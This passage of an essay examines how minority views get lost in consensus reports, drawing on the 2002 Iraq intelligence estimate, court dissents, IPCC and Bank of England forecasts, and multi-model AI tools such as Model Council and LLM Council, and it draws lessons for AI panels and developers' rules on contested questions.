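A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. If a drafting agency rejects a major conclusion, the estimate includes that agency's view, as Waas (2006) explains in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*. The estimate is therefore a consensus answer with minority reports. In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. An estimate normally takes months, but the agencies finished this one in three weeks, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

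Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They based this partly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) record that two departments disagreed.

| | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
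|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department | Probably not | The evidence is inadequate |

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought the tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably for artillery rockets. It relied partly on the Energy Department's technical experts, who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. It also noted that Iraq wanted very large quantities and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. INR accepted that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort, but saw no compelling case that the country had a coordinated programme, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon.

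The Energy Department rejected the same evidence but accepted the majority's conclusion. A count of the agencies' verdicts on the nuclear programme would have placed the department with the majority and hidden its technical experts' objection. The votes on each premise can matter here as much as they did in the earlier example of three agents and a drug.

The Air Force's intelligence director dissented on another point, the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. A format that invites dissent can still undercount it. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that he had also disagreed with the estimate's judgement on drones, and that he probably hadn't joined the Air Force's footnote because the process moved so fast.

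According to Waas, US inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq's nuclear programme had been dormant for more than a decade and that Iraq had used the tubes only for conventional artillery. The dissenters had been right about the tubes. But the agencies had also wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the key judgments contain no dissent on that point. Because all the agencies shared this error, no method of reporting disagreement could have warned readers about it.

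### What happened to the dissents

A week before the vote in Congress, the CIA released an unclassified version known as the white paper. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The white paper named none of the dissenting agencies. Where agencies had disagreed, it used phrases such as "most analysts believe", and it explained only once why "some" analysts disagreed. It also dropped the list of confidence levels and turned judgements into statements of fact by removing "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings.

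The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that officials told Senate staff they had removed "we" for stylistic reasons, because the paper would represent the whole government. The change from agencies to analysts may have done more damage. "Some analysts" could be a few individuals anywhere in the government. The Senate committee noted that the Air Force had primary responsibility for analysing drone technology, so identifying the dissenters would have informed readers more than giving their number.

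Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes a draft of the white paper from July 2002, before the senators had asked for the estimate, so the paper was not simply a careless summary. The public version also left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons, so not every omission made Iraq look more dangerous.

According to Waas, the one-page summary for President Bush did include the view of INR and the Energy Department that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Less than a week later, Bush told the public that Iraq had tried to buy tubes for centrifuges, without mentioning the disagreement. Waas relied partly on unnamed officials, and the administration had refused to release the summary. If his account is right, one sentence was enough to inform Bush of the dissent but did not ensure that he would pass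 it on.

Another of INR's dissents was hard to find. Page 24 of the estimate discussed Iraq's attempts to obtain uranium abroad, but INR's opinion that the claims about Africa were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84. Condoleezza Rice, then the president's national security adviser, played it down as "a kind of a standard INR footnote" while speaking to reporters aboard Air Force One in July 2003, according to a White House transcript (2003). Some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's own declaration of its weapons programmes, also omitted the dissent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

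Members of Congress could read the full 92-page National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, but few did. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey by The Hill, reported in *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the full text before the vote on the war, while the offices of 38 said the senator had not or could not recall. The Intelligence Committee's spokeswoman said there was no record of who had read it. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Jackson suspects that 22 is too high, because by then it was embarrassing not to have read it.

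We also can't tell how many votes would have changed if more members of Congress had read the full estimate. Senator Bob Graham said that reading it, with its dissents and conditions, led him to vote against the war. Senator Pat Roberts also read it and believed afterward that Iraq had the weapons.

An Energy Department analyst told the Senate committee that the estimate was fair in the end because it contained his department's position on the tubes. But recording a dissent satisfies the dissenter more reliably than it informs the person deciding. An AI panel's minority report could easily fail to reach that person if another model condenses it or a user forwards only the recommendation. Putting the dissent beside the claim it disputes might help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The Energy Department's objection was in the same paragraph as the majority's view of the tubes, and the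 white paper still didn't attribute it to the department.

### Dissent in the courts

Appeal courts routinely publish dissents, so researchers can study hundreds of them. Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, treat dissenting as a choice with drawbacks and benefits. Writing a dissent takes time and may annoy colleagues. The main benefit is influence, which they measure by how often later judges cite the dissent.

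Their model shows why a missing dissent is weak evidence of agreement. Suppose each of $n$ judges independently favours the appellant with probability $p$, and disagreement leads to a published dissent with probability $d$. The probability of a dissent is then

$$P_d = d\,[1 - p^n - (1-p)^n]$$

If each judge independently has a probability of $p = 0.7$ of favouring the same one of two outcomes, a panel of three disagrees 63 per cent of the time and a panel of nine 96 per cent. If only one disagreement in ten leads to a dissent, dissents will appear in 6.3 per cent of cases with three judges and 9.6 per cent with nine. The larger panel raises the rate by only about half in this example, and at most roughly doubles it in the others that Epstein and colleagues calculate. The actual difference is far larger. About 62 per cent of US Supreme Court cases had a dissent, compared with just under 8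 per cent of published decisions in a sample from the federal courts of appeals, which usually sit in panels of three.

Epstein and colleagues conclude that lower-court judges are more reluctant to dissent than Supreme Court justices. The Supreme Court also takes harder cases, which probably explains some of the difference in dissent rates. But workload also seems to matter within the lower courts, where a 10 per cent increase in cases per judge was associated with a fall of about 7 per cent in the dissent rate. Readers therefore can't tell from a unanimous decision whether all the judges agreed or one disagreed but was too busy to dissent.

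Judges also change sides before publication, usually towards the majority. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the Supreme Court in which at least one justice changed votes in 36.6 per cent of cases. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5 per cent of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, and moved the other way in 3.3 per cent. Some of these changes may reflect good arguments, but the published votes don't show which ones.

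Most published dissents have little visible influence. Epstein and colleagues examined 206 Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion, and the Court never cited 175 of those dissents. On average it cited the majority opinion 7.8 times and the dissent 0.24 times. In the courts of appeals, other judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of 80 dissents.

Citations are a narrow measure of a dissent's influence, though, because lower courts have to follow the majority and so have little reason to cite the dissent, even if it has the better argument. A dissent can also change the majority opinion. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions were 41 per cent longer when a judge dissented, and still about 1,380 words longer after the researchers adjusted for several other differences between cases. The researchers treat the extra length as a burden on the majority, but it may help readers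 if it answers the objection. A minority report that an AI system adds after writing its recommendation would not change the recommendation in this way.

Dissents may also help direct reviewers' attention. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9.0 per cent of cases in which a lower-court judge had dissented and 1.7 per cent of those without a dissent. The dissents may not have caused the extra reviews, because difficult cases attract both, although Epstein and colleagues note that studies with more controls find a similar pattern. This suggests that disagreement can be useful even if the final user never reads the dissent, because someone with more time or expertise can use it to choose which decisions to check.

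### Ranges and scenarios in official forecasts

A group seeking consensus can also leave out a possibility that nobody formally defended as a minority view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected in its 2007 report that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it well.

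Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and two colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in Science the same year. They argued that an assessment built on agreement can leave out or play down the more extreme outcomes, and that policymakers need to know about these too. An engineer planning a sea wall, for example, may care more about the worst plausible sea-level rise than about the range most scientists can agree on.

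The IPCC had a reasonable defence. It stated the omission and warned that larger values were possible, and inventing a precise figure for the ice would have been misleading. But "18 to 59 centimetres" is easy to repeat without the qualification. The Iraq dissents were lost in a similar way, though they recorded an agency's opinion rather than a gap in knowledge.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave likely ranges of sea level rise by 2100 for several levels of emissions, which together ran from 28 centimetres to about 1 metre. It stated separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. A planner can use the likely range for ordinary decisions and the higher figure for a nuclear power station on the coast.

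Since 1996, the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands widen into the future. The darkest band is meant to contain inflation on 30 occasions out of 100, and the whole fan on 90. The fan represents the collective judgement of the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates. It shows a distribution of outcomes, not of members' views. As with a linear pool of experts' forecasts, its width doesn't show whether the members disagree, so a committee split 5 to 4 could publish the same fan as a united one.

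Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended abolishing its fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations and attracted little public attention, and that the Bank could convey their useful content more directly. He proposed publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast instead. Unlike a fan chart, which shows that inflation might be higher but not why, a scenario can show what would happen to inflation and interest rates if, say, wages kept rising faster than expected.

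In late 2024, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set out three cases for how long high inflation might persist, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios beside its main forecast. In November 2025, when the committee voted 5 to 4 to keep interest rates unchanged, its minutes included a short, named statement from each member. The minutes had long shown how each member voted, and the statements also let readers compare their reasons.

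Without probabilities, scenarios don't let a reader tell a serious risk from a remote one. They also describe what might happen in the economy, whereas in the members' statements each member explains what they would do about it. Two members who expect the same inflation could still vote differently because one worries more about unemployment.

### AI products that show where models differ

In February 2026, the AI search company Perplexity introduced Model Council, which sends one question to three models. According to CIOL, a separate model then reviews their responses, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that shows where the models agreed and differed. Gend's *Perplexity Model Council* (2026) describes a table of the agreements, the differences and what each model alone contributed.

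This is closer to a minority report than an ordinary merged answer is, but the user still depends on the synthesiser. If it treats a real conflict as a difference in wording, as the aggregator did in the cancer case in Zhu and colleagues' audit, the table may not show the conflict. Users also can't easily tell whether the synthesiser has resolved a conflict or hidden it unless they read the original responses. The combination of models can vary too, so a 2 to 1 split may not mean the same thing from one month to the next.

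Microsoft introduced a similar feature in March 2026 for Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long research reports. Microsoft says this version, also called Model Council, gives the same question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. It keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Users can check the summary against the reports, but few may do so, judging by how rarely senators read past five pages before a vote on war. When the two models disagree, neither is in the majority, so the feature can't identify a minority view.

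At the same time, Microsoft launched Critique, a second feature in which GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it before the user sees the result. *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that Critique is the default when Researcher chooses the models automatically, and that Council is optional. Users who keep the default therefore get an answer improved by one model's objections but do not see those objections separately. At launch, Council was open only to customers in Microsoft's early-access programme.

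The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small open-source program called LLM Council in November 2025. Several models answer a question and rank one another's anonymized responses, then a "chairman" model writes the final answer. The user can also read the individual responses and rankings.

There seem to be no published data on whether people make better decisions with any of these tools. The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher* reports that Critique beat a single model in ten domains on the DRACO benchmark, but gives no such result for Council. The Critique scores measure the quality of reports, not what readers do with them.

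Microsoft (2026) states in a roadmap entry that Council is meant to let people make high-stakes decisions "with greater confidence". Confidence is a poor measure of success because, in the experiments with used cars and with panels of advisers, agreement made people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right.

### Developers' rules for contested questions

The written principles that developers give their models also affect how much disagreement users see. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold, and by default not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also warns against false balance, asking Claude to hold back mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence,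 and to state the facts plainly where the evidence is clear.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, has a similar default. The model should describe the significant views fairly, without taking sides on moral questions or treating a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one. The Spec goes further than Anthropic's document because it includes an instruction to explain how much support each view has and to give each one attention accordingly. This is close to the remedy for false balance that Sorensen and colleagues proposed. It is hard to follow because models' estimates of public opinion are often badly wrong, and support among experts can differ greatly from support among the public.

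Both companies therefore ask for something like an Overton-style answer on questions of value and a direct answer on questions of settled fact. The model has to classify each question as one or the other, and the user may not notice that it has done so. It can create a false controversy by treating a vaccine's safety as a matter of opinion, or hide a value judgement by treating a trade-off between cost and safety as a technical matter.

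These rules concern what a model tells a person, but they also affect panels. If five agents all follow a rule against taking sides, they may return five balanced answers, much as repeated runs of one chat model would, and an aggregator could report those answers as unanimous. To find out which considerations divide the agents, the designer would have to ask each one to argue from a stated set of priorities, as Sela did with the AI Council, and label the results as assigned positions.
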